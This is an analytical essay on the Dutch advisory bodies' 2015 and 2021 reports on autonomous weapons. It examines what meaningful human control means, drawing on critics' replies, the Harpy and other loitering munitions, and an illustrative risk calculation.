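# Would a state ever build a weapon beyond human control?

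## What was claimed about weapons beyond human control, and by whom?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A few such weapons exist, and the idea dates back at least to the Second World War, when Germany used an acoustic torpedo that ran for 400 metres, then switched on microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Since 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of an attack people may hand to a machine. Much of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

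In October 2015, two Dutch advisory bodies wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no state was likely to want a weapon beyond human control, even if engineers could make one. They were the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, from its Dutch name), which advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV).

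### The request

On 7 April 2015 the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, and the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, wrote to the chairs of the two bodies. The ministers noted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but that their development was "no longer a fanciful idea". They asked what role autonomous weapons could play in military action, who would be accountable for their use, whether existing law was adequate, how to view calls for a moratorium, and how the Netherlands could best contribute to the international debate. The government had already stated, in a letter to parliament of November 2013, that the Dutch armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so.

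In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on a framework for them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted an outright ban. In July 2015, while the Dutch committee was at work, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

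Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, chaired the joint committee. Its other members were academics, several of them international lawyers, and it consulted four outside experts, including an ethicist, a defence research scientist and a programme director from the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Because the technology was moving quickly and the debate was far from settled, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner concentrated on the next ten years, a period that ended in October 2025, and advised the government to review their work after five years. They discussed what might come after those ten years only briefly, and the claim about what states would want comes from that discussion.

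### The loop, narrow and wide

The two bodies began with the tasks that a weapon performs by itself. Some of these, such as mid-air refueling, matter little to the debate because they involve no decision to use force. The *critical functions* are selecting a target and engaging it, and a weapon counts as autonomous only if it performs both without a person.

Most writers on the subject describe where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the process of choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in the loop*, a person picks the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon carries out the attack. Guided munitions have worked this way for decades. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon picks individual targets itself, while people know what type of target it will attack and can step in. Examples include the Patriot air defence system and the Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing gun that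 protects frigates from incoming missiles. But an engagement may be so short that the operator cannot prevent a mistaken shot and can only shut the system down afterwards.

A weapon with a human *out of the loop* searches a set area for a set time and attacks whatever matches its programmed criteria. Nobody can halt the attack once the weapon is activated. The two bodies knew of only a few weapons in service that fitted this description, chiefly the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar installations.

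They reserved the name "autonomous weapon" for this last group. Under their definition, such a weapon selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, and a human decides to deploy it on the understanding that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". This is narrower than common usage. A Goalkeeper chooses its own targets, but it falls outside the Dutch definition because its operator can switch it off. A fire-and-forget missile is also excluded, even though nobody can redirect it in flight, because a person chose its target.

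So the ordinary autonomous weapon of 2015 is already one that people cannot call back. To see why the two bodies did not regard it as out of control, one needs their other distinction. What the weapon does by itself, selecting and attacking a particular target, they called the *narrow loop*. Around it lies the *wider loop*, the whole process by which armed forces plan and order an attack. NATO divides that process into six phases:

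1. settling the end state and the commander's objectives;
2. developing and ranking targets;
3. analysing the available capabilities;
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces;
5. planning and carrying out the mission;
6. assessing the result.

An autonomous weapon becomes active only in the fifth phase, when someone switches it on. By then people have decided what kind of target it may attack, where, and for how long.

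From this the Advisory Council on International Affairs concluded that, strictly speaking, the weapon decides nothing. The two bodies argued that it applies rules written by humans to signals from its sensors. A person still makes the real decision to use force, but makes it earlier, when a commander chooses to deploy and activate the weapon. That places a heavy burden on the commander, who cannot control the weapon after launch and so must know beforehand how likely the sensors are to mistake one thing for another and whether the software leaves room for false targets.

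According to the foreword of the Dutch original, the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), the ministers' second question was about "betekenisvolle menselijke interventie", or meaningful human *intervention*. The English version has "meaningful human control", and both texts answer in terms of control. This may just be loose drafting, but the two words differ in meaning. Nobody can intervene in an attack that cannot be stopped, but by the two bodies' reasoning people can still control it through the limits they set beforehand.

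### The weapon no state was thought likely to want

The two bodies treated the *fully autonomous weapon* as a separate category beyond these weapons. They discussed it in terms of artificial intelligence, which they divided into limited systems such as spam filters and the chess computer Deep Blue, human-level general intelligence, and superintelligence. A weapon that could attack targets nobody had programmed into it would need a high level of artificial intelligence and an ability to learn. It might then form its own rules of conduct. If it acted on rules it had learned or made for itself, and selected and attacked targets with no human involvement, people would be outside even the wider loop, and the weapon would be "entirely outside human control".

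A few lines later there is a different description, in which a fully autonomous weapon would run the entire targeting process itself, from formulating the military objective to fixing the time and place of the attack. The machine would take over from the first NATO phase onwards.

| Position of the human | Who picks the individual target? | Can people stop the attack after activation? | Who sets the objective, time and place? | Example from 2015 |
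|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person | With some weapons | People | Tomahawk cruise missile |
| On the loop | The weapon | Yes, though perhaps too late for a single engagement | People | Goalkeeper, Patriot |
| Out of the loop ("autonomous") | The weapon | No | People | Harpy |
| Beyond the wider loop ("fully autonomous") | The weapon | No | The weapon | None |

The two descriptions of the last category differ. A missile could learn for itself how to recognise a tank while a commander still chose the battlefield and the hour, and a machine could in principle carry out every phase of an operation on fixed rules without learning anything. The two bodies treated learning and running the whole process as one development. That did little harm for their purposes in 2015, when neither was in sight, but it matters for the claim, which rests only on the second description.

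The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner made the claim three times, in slightly different words. In the chapter on definitions, they considered it unlikely that "a state" would want to develop or commission a weapon that runs the whole targeting process. In the chapter on human control, they changed this to "any state". In the conclusions, they wrote more strongly that they failed to see why a state would want one. The first two wordings are forecasts that leave room for an exception, while the last is closer to an admission that they could not think of a motive. They did not follow any of the three statements with a reason.

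Each time, the sentence begins by setting technical feasibility aside. The two bodies separately thought that nobody would develop such weapons within the next few decades, but they meant their doubt about motive to hold even if that forecast proved wrong.

The claim is narrow. It covers only states, and the two bodies thought that groups which ignore international law might well have a lower threshold for using force. It concerns what a state would *want* to develop or commission, not what it might end up with. It also covers only a machine that sets its own military objective, so a government that bought thousands of weapons it could not recall, each hunting for a type of target its officers had chosen, would not be a counterexample. The two bodies expected purchases of this sort, as their first recommendation was that autonomous weapons would have a role in a technologically advanced Dutch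 force, always under meaningful human control.

### Aiming at it, accepting it, falling into it

A state could end up with a weapon beyond its control in more than one way, and an argument that rules out one way may not rule out the others.

A state could *aim* to build a weapon beyond human control. Its government would ask for a weapon that humans couldn't control, and would consider it defective if they could. The Dutch claim is about this case.

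A state could *accept* a loss of control, without wanting it, to gain something else. The ministers' letter of April 2015 gives a mild example. Operators set the Goalkeeper and the Patriot to work more automatically as the threat grows and the time to respond shrinks, because a slower defence would fail, but they still watch these systems continuously. An autonomous weapon, as the two bodies defined it, requires the state to accept more, because the commander deploys it knowing that the attack cannot be called off. In return, the weapon can fight where signals do not reach and spares soldiers some of the danger.

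A state could also end up with a weapon beyond human control without intending to. The same chapter that casts doubt on whether any state would want a fully autonomous weapon describes how this might happen. Weapons might learn from experience and change the rules that people gave them. Armed forces might transfer some or all command and control to computers, which could then activate autonomous weapons by accident. Systems might also grow so complex that people lose most of their control over them. The Advisory Council on International Affairs cited the political scientist Armin Krishnan and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who expected the human role in choosing targets to shrink gradually because the technology advances in small steps. The two bodies did not rule out that meaningful human control would be "partially or largely wiped out" in the long term.

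The two views are consistent, because a state can lose control of a weapon without wanting to. But the admission makes the claim less reassuring. If learning and complexity can weaken human control, the good sense of governments does not guarantee that they will keep it. The two bodies therefore told states to keep a close watch on artificial intelligence and robotics.

Their account of control implies a greater danger than they fully spelled out. They wrote that meaningful human control requires people to be able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in a given situation and to explain its behaviour afterwards. If a Goalkeeper behaves unexpectedly, an operator can still switch the gun off, but control over a weapon that nobody can stop depends entirely on prediction. A learning system of that kind could slip out of control even while a commander kept setting its area, time limit and target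 type as before.

Whether a state accepts a loss of control or falls into it depends on what the people responsible knew when they made their choice. The distinction may blur in practice, because a series of small concessions, each made knowingly and for a good reason, could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose.

The word *intrinsically* matters because calling a weapon out of control may only mean that someone used it badly, while calling it intrinsically beyond control means that no one could control it, however they used it. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, makes a similar distinction. It prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can control as the law requires. The two bodies gave the example of a computer virus that is aimed at an enemy's military communications but also knocks out those of the emergency services. The law also forbids setting fire to a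 building in a populated area, because the flames may spread, but that rule restricts a way of fighting rather than a type of weapon.

On this test, how much control people kept over the autonomous weapons of 2015 depended on how the weapons were used, so they were not intrinsically uncontrollable. The two bodies quoted the British organisation Article 36, which holds that control shrinks as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader target criteria and among more objects that might match them. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape may be predictable in an empty desert but may strike a school bus in a town. A commander can adjust all of these conditions, but would have nothing left to adjust if the machine chose its own objective, time and place. This is why the fully autonomous weapon, as the two bodies described it, would be intrinsically uncontrollable.

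### The follow-up and the call for a ban

On 30 June 2020, the Dutch government asked for an update. In parliament, a 2019 motion by Sven Koopmans had called for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction, with autonomous weapons in mind, and in May 2021 another member, Salima Belhaj, proposed banning autonomous weapons. The two bodies prepared their answer for a CCW review conference due at the end of 2021. The English text, the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), is dated 11 April 2022.

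The 2021 report urged the government to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons through an additional protocol to the CCW, and called this its most important change from 2015. The 2015 report had rejected a moratorium as neither useful nor workable, because civilian and military technology overlapped too much, only five states had shown support, and without agreed definitions it was unclear what a moratorium would cover. The 2021 report still considered a moratorium inappropriate, although about 30 countries now wanted one. It argued that existing law already forbids the use of fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon cannot itself distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh civilian harm against military advantage or take precautions. A protocol would put that prohibition in writing.

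The scope of the ban is harder to determine because the meaning of "fully autonomous" had changed. In 2015 the Advisory Council on International Affairs defined ordinary autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage specific targets without human involvement *in the narrow loop*. The later definition of *fully* autonomous weapons is almost identical but omits the words *in the narrow loop*. The two bodies had by then replaced the loop vocabulary, which they thought had not helped the international talks, with a scale of five levels based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a weapon selects targets and starts an attack on the basis of mission goals "defined at the planning/activation stage", with no further human involvement. Such a weapon pursues goals set by people rather than formulating its own, and in the terms of 2015 it would have been an ordinary autonomous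 weapon under human control in the wider loop.

Other parts of the follow-up keep the older, stricter idea. The summary describes fully autonomous weapons as systems that teach themselves rules, and the Advisory Council on International Affairs said it was keeping its 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which concerns attacks that cannot be stopped. It also moved the Harpy, its main example of an autonomous weapon in 2015, to the list of *semi*-autonomous systems, which it wanted the Netherlands to regulate and to buy. These positions are hard to reconcile. If the ban applies to machines that write their own rules and run the whole targeting process, it forbids what the two bodies had thought no state was likely to want, but if it applies to everything on the fifth level, it covers weapons that states already own.

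The summary of the follow-up and its ten recommendations do not repeat the doubt about motive. They describe a rivalry instead, with the United States, China and Russia spending tens of billions of euros on disruptive military technology, and Israel, Turkey and South Korea close behind. This does not refute the 2015 claim. The two bodies report that many of the new systems in use were semi-autonomous, with people keeping some form of control, and a race to acquire those is no evidence that anyone wants a weapon that sets its own objectives. The race does show that governments are spending heavily on machines that carry out more of an attack by themselves, which is relevant to what they may come to accept or end up with unintentionally.

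## Is a weapon that cannot be stopped after launch still under human control?

An autonomous weapon, as the Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee defined it, cannot be stopped once it is launched, but they still considered it under human control if people had set its limits beforehand. Critics replied that this leaves out the most important part of control. If the critics are right that a weapon nobody can stop is already out of control in an important sense, then at least one state has wanted such a weapon, because Israel built the Harpy. The claim that no state would want a weapon beyond human control would then hold only for the extreme case of a machine that sets its own objectives.

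### What ends at launch

The critics' case comes down to three steps:

1. Control over an action includes the power to correct a mistake when it comes to light.
2. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch takes that power away.
3. So part of control ends at launch, whatever people decided beforehand.

Suppose a commander launches a weapon to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a valley. Every report says the civilians have fled, but ten minutes later a drone shows families driving back in on tractors. The commander made a careful decision based on good information, and the weapon is working as it should. The families' return would have changed that decision, but the commander can no longer stop the weapon.

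The two Dutch bodies tied control to prediction. On that view, the power to correct a weapon is useful only where prediction may fail, so a predictable enough weapon can be under control without it. But an example in their own report, taken from an article by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, points the other way. NASA could have designed the early Mars rovers to run entirely by themselves, but a single fault might then have ended a very expensive mission, so it chose a system that people could correct from Earth. The engineers did not trust their predictions about an unfamiliar place. A commander has even less reason to trust predictions about a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to make them fail.

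The third step is less controversial than it looks. The Advisory Council on International Affairs conceded that people have less control over an autonomous weapon after activation than a rifleman has over a rifle, or a fighter pilot over the weapons used in a dogfight. Both sides therefore accept that people lose some control at launch, but they disagree about whether enough remains. The three steps can't settle that because they don't establish how much control is lost.

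### PAX's reply and the Dutch defence

PAX (2015), a peace organisation and a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, responded to the Dutch report in November, a month after it came out. It welcomed the report's attention to meaningful human control but objected to nearly all the conclusions the two bodies drew from it.

In its reply, PAX calls the loop a loophole. PAX argues that the two bodies widened the loop from selecting and attacking targets to the whole targeting process, which let them call the weapon controlled because humans had control during planning. PAX says this places control so early that no meaningful control remains over selection and attack.

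PAX also used one of the report's own statements against it. The two bodies had written that for at least ten years people would have to make the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precaution that international humanitarian law requires. PAX answered that people control those judgements in a meaningful way only if they also control target selection and the attack. This is a strong point for proportionality, because whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians depends on who is near the target at that moment. A planner who doesn't know which target the weapon will pick can only estimate this for the area as a whole.

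PAX also objected to how the report divided the subject. The report attributed loss of control only to machines that it said no state was likely to want. PAX wrote that this gives the reader the feeling that the report defines the problem away.

The Dutch defence is that people exercise real control when they limit a weapon's target type, area and time of operation. According to the 2015 report, these limits can go a long way towards determining whether an attack is effective, lawful and legitimate. If a weapon responds only to a certain kind of radar signal, over a certain stretch of coast, for twenty minutes, then as long as it works, it won't attack a truck, a radar in the next province, or anything after the twenty minutes have passed. The limits still apply when the weapon selects its target, even if the commander is no longer involved. PAX therefore overstated its case, because people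 who set narrow limits do control target selection, though only by ruling targets out.

Ordinary warfare offers the defence some support. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) asked whether meaningful control over a squad storming a building lies with the senior commander who set the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorised the mission, or each soldier who fires. They considered each of these decisions significant. Armies have always spread control over several levels, and the wider loop describes that arrangement. But a soldier who enters the room can still hold fire on seeing a child, and no person is in that position when an autonomous weapon attacks.

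The Dutch cabinet sided with the two bodies. A government text held by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, repeats their account of the wider loop. A document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, dates the cabinet's response to 4 March 2016. According to the same document, the green party GroenLinks objected that the government was wrong to support weapons with control only "in the wider loop".

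Amoroso and Tamburrini made a narrower criticism than PAX's in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. They accepted that the Dutch approach may have some use in *deliberate targeting*, where planners know that a military object exists and can map it, but thought it offered little help in *dynamic targeting*, where forces attack targets that turn up during an operation. A state has a duty of care towards civilians, they argued, but none of its people can influence what happens after the weapon is released. They thought this problem was greatest for weapons that loiter, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is still searching. They also cited the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to strengthen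 the law of armed conflict and in 2019 rejected control in the wider loop as an adequate account of what that law requires.

This criticism identifies the problem better than PAX's does. Planning can give people real control over an attack on a known target, such as a bridge, but much less when they are waiting to see what targets appear.

### Rocks, bullets and ballistic missiles

The most serious objection to the critics is that people have never been able to recall most of their weapons. In May 2014, ICRAC listed three minimum standards for meaningful human control. A commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. Someone must actively think about the attack and have enough time to deliberate. And there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

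Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Commanders have lacked perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area at least since the catapult, and only modern projectiles can be redirected or aborted in flight. ICRAC's standards would arguably outlaw whole classes of accepted weapons, including the sling, and would still not identify what is new about autonomy. In Horowitz and Scharre's view, even a fire-and-forget missile is under effective control, because trained operators understand its limits and how it behaves in particular surroundings. The two Dutch bodies repeated the point about the catapult in their report.

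Control can't always require recall, because then nearly every shot ever fired would have been uncontrolled. That doesn't refute the three-step argument, which is only that *part* of control ends at launch. An archer also loses part of it on releasing the string, but the loss hardly matters, because the arrow lands a moment later, close to where the archer aimed, and little can change in between.

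A ballistic missile is a harder case because it may fly for many minutes and cause enormous destruction. But someone fixed its target before launch, so the commander could find out who lives there and estimate the harm. People may still walk into the area during the flight, and a recall would then have saved them, but the commander is uncertain only about what happens in one known place over a short, known time.

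An autonomous weapon leaves more undecided at launch. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a commentary on a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), describes the difference as people deciding first and the processing of sensor signals then determining the exact object, time and place of the strike. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise trace the core problem to the weapon being triggered by its environment, as a mine is. The commander has to anticipate every object that the weapon might mistake for a target, in circumstances that the commander hasn't seen.

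Horowitz and Scharre fairly answer that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and that a computer then guides the missile. There is no sharp line between such a missile and a loitering munition. But the pilot has chosen one aircraft and fires within seconds or minutes, while the person who launches a loitering munition has chosen only a kind of object and may wait hours for the weapon to find one. How much a launch leaves undecided, and for how long, is a better measure of lost control than whether anyone can recall the weapon.

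Horowitz and Scharre themselves note that, unlike a rock, an autonomous weapon that fails could, in theory, attack a large number of wrong targets. A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can attack only one wrong target, but an army may launch many with the same software, and all of them may share the fault.

### The Harpy, and a munition that people can call off

The Harpy is the standard example of a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), describes how weapons of this family attack air defences. The weapon follows satellite coordinates or a preprogrammed route to a set area, where it switches on a seeker to search for radar signals. If a signal fits its criteria, the weapon attacks the source. The newer Harpy NG can carry several scenarios and rank its targets, so that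 it moves on to a secondary kind of target if it can't find the preferred one.

The commander has a good deal of control over what the Harpy strikes. People choose the area, the flying time and the type of radar. A radar signal also identifies its source more reliably than a warm engine or a vehicle's outline does. On a stretch of front line where only the enemy operates radars, a commander may be fairly confident that whatever the Harpy strikes will be a lawful target.

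The commander doesn't know which radar the weapon will strike, when it will strike, or who will be nearby. The seeker detects the radar's emissions but not what is around it. If the enemy has parked a mobile radar beside a hospital since the last reconnaissance flight, the weapon may cause unlawful harm even though it has correctly identified a military target. Limits on target type don't prevent this, and limits on area and time help only as far as the commander can predict where the radars and civilians will be.

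Some later weapons let their operators choose whether to supervise them after launch. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen counted four operational loitering munitions, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves after launch. One was the Harpy. The other three, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, also had a mode with a human in the loop. Armed forces seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles they apparently preferred the other mode, in which the munition searches with optical and infrared sensors while an operator supervises. The operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, and can then order the munition to destroy itself, resume its search or, in some cases, fly home.

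So the same aircraft can be impossible to stop after launch on one day and have an abort link on the next. For such systems, control after launch depends on the mode people select, so knowing which weapon was used isn't enough to tell whether a given attack was under control.

An abort link does not guarantee a good decision either. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with a human in the loop, and hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. The link meant that a person could have refused that attack, but it had no bearing on whether they should have.

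### What an abort link needs

An abort link is useful only if several conditions hold at once. Most obviously, the munition has to send back pictures or data, and the operator's command has to reach it. An autonomous weapon can still fight where signals do not reach, but its operator cannot use an abort link to stop it.

Much therefore depends on what the munition does when the link breaks. If it carries on, the operator can no longer stop it. If it destroys itself or stops searching, losing the signal makes the attack less likely, and people keep some control through a choice they made at the design stage. The GGE's draft of July 2024 would have states limit the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. It listed deactivation by an operator "and/or" mechanisms by which the weapon destroys or disables itself as means of doing so, so a munition with a timer and no link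 at all might qualify. Article 36 welcomed both means but warned states against seeing them as a solution in themselves.

The operator also needs time. A Goalkeeper crew may have none for an individual shot. The operator of a loitering munition has from when it settles on a target until an abort no longer works. If that period is long, the operator can look again or ask someone else, but in three seconds they can do little more than react.

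Finally, someone has to be watching and understand what they see. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued that operators need the information behind the machine's choice in a form people can interpret, and an explanation of why the machine is about to act. They noted that systems built on deep neural networks mostly can't provide either. They also wanted operators trained against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. As an example of what this bias can lead to, they cited the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq War and killed the pilots, although its operators had the formal power to intervene.

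When any of these conditions fails, the link is only nominal. Horowitz and Scharre described the extreme case, a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. That person fires every shot but has no information that would give them a reason to refuse. The two Dutch bodies agreed that this isn't meaningful control. An operator who has an abort button, but must follow forty munitions with a few seconds for each, has hardly more control. The GGE's draft covered such cases by extending its description of autonomous weapons to those that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported this addition because it would close a loophole.

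All this weakens the contrast between weapons that people can and can't stop after launch. A working link to the weapon lets people correct a mistake, but a link that gives them no real chance to intervene may cause harm if it leads a commander to set wider limits before launch, expecting somebody to step in later.

### A worked example

How much can limits before launch achieve by themselves? The figures that follow are invented, and describe no real weapon.

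A munition flies at 150 km/h, and its sensors cover a strip of ground 4 km wide. If it never covers the same ground twice, it searches 600 km² an hour, so it searches 300 km² in half an hour and 3,000 km² in five hours. The area contains, on average, one civilian object per 1,000 km² that resembles the target, and the munition mistakes such an object for the target in one of every ten encounters.

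In a half-hour search, the munition meets an average of 0.3 look-alikes and makes an average of 0.03 false matches. In a five-hour search, it makes an average of 0.3 false matches. If the look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of false matches. That chance is about 3% for the half-hour search and about 26% for the five-hour search.

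| Search | Civilian look-alikes per 1,000 km² | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, 300 km² | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Five hours, 3,000 km² | 1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Half an hour, 300 km² | 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Five hours, 3,000 km² | 10 | 3 | 95% |

Nobody can stop the munition in any of these cases. The software, the sensors and the order to attack are also the same, yet one commander accepts a risk of 3% and another a risk of 95%. This comparison is the strongest support for the Dutch position, because the limits that people set before launch account for the entire difference between the first two rows.

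The third row supports the critics. A half-hour search is fairly safe when there is one look-alike per 1,000 km², but when there are ten it is as dangerous as the five-hour search. If families return to the valley on their tractors just after launch, the risk moves from the first row to the third, although nobody has changed an order or broken a limit. A commander with an abort link could respond to the change, but a commander without one would be relying on an estimate that is no longer true.

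The risk to civilian objects also depends on whether real targets are present. Suppose the area holds one real target per 1,000 km², which the munition recognises nine times out of ten. Because the munition destroys itself in its first attack, it will often hit a real target before it finds a look-alike. The chance that it strikes a civilian object during the five-hour search then falls from 26% to about 10%. A long search is most dangerous when the enemy has left and only look-alikes remain.

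On the same figures, an operator who uses an abort link to catch half of all false matches in time lowers the risk of the five-hour search from 26% to about 14%. That is still more than four times the 3% risk of the half-hour search with no link. To make up for the looser limits and reach 3%, the operator would have to catch nine out of ten false matches throughout the five hours.

The calculation assumes that the commander knows how common the look-alikes are and how often the munition errs, but test results may not carry over to the battlefield. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that automatic target recognition deteriorates quickly in more cluttered surroundings and worse weather. Errors may also be correlated. If the software always mistakes a certain make of tractor for a target, a hundred munitions will make the same mistake wherever they encounter one.

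### How much control is enough?

If control comes in degrees, someone has to say which degree is enough. Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of measure, which users combine to suit the situation:

- limits on the weapon: the type of target and task, the area and duration of its operation, the scale of its effects, and mechanisms to deactivate it or make it fail safely;
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates;
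- a role for people during the operation, in which a user supervises the weapon and intervenes where necessary.

In their view, the law requires users to have enough control to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in an attack and to keep those effects within legal limits. They add that more control may be needed on ethical grounds, especially when the targets are people. Their scheme accommodates both sides of the Dutch dispute, since the first two kinds of measure mostly provide control before launch and the third restores it afterward. Because supervision applies only "where necessary", a weapon without an abort link isn't automatically ruled out, but its user has to compensate with tighter limits of the other kinds.

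Horowitz and Scharre give a less demanding account of human control, which doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene after launch. People must make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Finally, the weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. The Advisory Council on International Affairs adopted these three components in 2015. The account does leave an identifiable commander responsible, partly because Horowitz and Scharre wanted to avoid failures for which nobody would be accountable.

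Accountability can also depend on decisions made long before a commander is involved. The Advisory Council on International Affairs cited three philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Jeroen van den Hoven, Phil Robichaud and Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argued that engineers allocate responsibility when they design a system. After a long mission involving many people, it may be hard to establish who was to blame for an unlawful strike. The two bodies therefore wanted designers to decide early which functions the machine would perform by itself. They also suggested fitting autonomous weapons with recorders so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

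Amoroso and Tamburrini's account is the strictest of these. They say human control must act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They apply these requirements through Noel Sharkey's scale of five levels, which the two Dutch bodies later used as well. By default, a person should choose the target, with or without suggestions from a program, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. It might be enough for a person to approve a target the program has selected when planners have already chosen the objective, or at sea or in a desert with no civilians nearby. For a system such as the American Phalanx gun, it might be enough for a person to supervise with the power to veto when the gun is defending people against incoming missiles. A weapon's ability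 to loiter, learn or swarm is a reason for stricter control. They consider the fifth level, where no person has any part after activation, incompatible with meaningful human control.

These accounts lead to different judgments of the invented half-hour munition. Suppose it searches an empty desert for armoured vehicles, with a 3% risk of a false match and no abort link. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it if the commander understood the risk and judged the attack lawful. Boulanin and colleagues could accept it if a 3% risk is low enough for reasonable certainty, though they set no figure. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it. Even in a desert, they want a person to check before an attack on occupied vehicles whether anyone inside has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Better sensors or a shorter search would lower the risk of a false match but wouldn't provide that check.

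## Why would a state refuse to build a weapon it could not control?

The two Dutch bodies gave no reason for doubting that a state would want a weapon beyond human control, but some reasons are easy to think of. A weapon that chose its own objectives might not obey the state that owned it or serve that state's aims. It might kill the state's own soldiers or start a war the state did not want. Officers would also have to answer for attacks they had never ordered.

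All of these reasons are self-interested, so they would motivate even a government that cared nothing for the law or for enemy civilians. That makes them more dependable than an appeal to conscience. But they protect people only to the extent that the weapon would also harm the state that owns it.

### A weapon with objectives of its own

A government that goes to war to recover a province wants the territory back with its towns still standing, and would like to stop fighting as soon as the enemy offers terms. A machine that sets its own military objective might try to destroy the enemy's army instead, and might still be fighting after the offer arrived. The government could then win every battle without getting what it went to war for.

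Governments accept the risk of letting others choose objectives partly because they can end the arrangement. They tell a general to hold a border and let the general decide what that takes, and they arm foreign militias whose aims only partly match their own, but they can dismiss the general or stop paying the militia. A government could not end its arrangement with a machine outside human control, so it would have less reason to accept the risk.

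The argument is weaker if the machine's objectives reliably match the government's. A government that trusted such a machine might not feel it was giving anything up. But it would need to be very confident, because it would discover any mismatch only from what the machine did, and by then it could not correct the machine.

### Friendly fire

The best evidence that armed forces reason from self-interest is that the United States developed a weapon and then declined to use it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts the case. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to find mobile missile launchers, whose crews hid, fired and moved on. It could fly about 110 km, search an area of about 160 km²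 and attack anything that matched its library of targets.

LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the weapon searched for longer or over a wider area. A data link could have solved the problem, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

This refusal went further than the Dutch claim requires. People would have chosen the area and the type of target for LOCAAS, which made it an ordinary autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon still thought it was too hard to control.

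The United States had accepted other weapons that attacked without further human action. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine on the deep ocean floor that listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them. CNAS considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly submarines would know which waters to avoid. A few years later, the Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile. If the target ship was not at the expected location, the missile searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The missile left service without seeing combat.

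The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept weapons that nobody could stop if it could be confident about what they would hit, as it could with CAPTOR. LOCAAS is also only one case, and cost played some part in the decision. The paper cites it as evidence of how careful the American military is.

The risk of friendly fire would give a government much less reason for restraint if it released such a weapon deep in enemy territory, far from its own troops and allies.

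### Wars that nobody ordered

A weapon that chose when and where to attack might strike across a border or during a ceasefire. The attacked government would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the strike was deliberate, and would have little reason to believe an enemy who blamed the software. A state that wanted a limited war, or no war, would therefore have a strong motive to choose the time and place itself.

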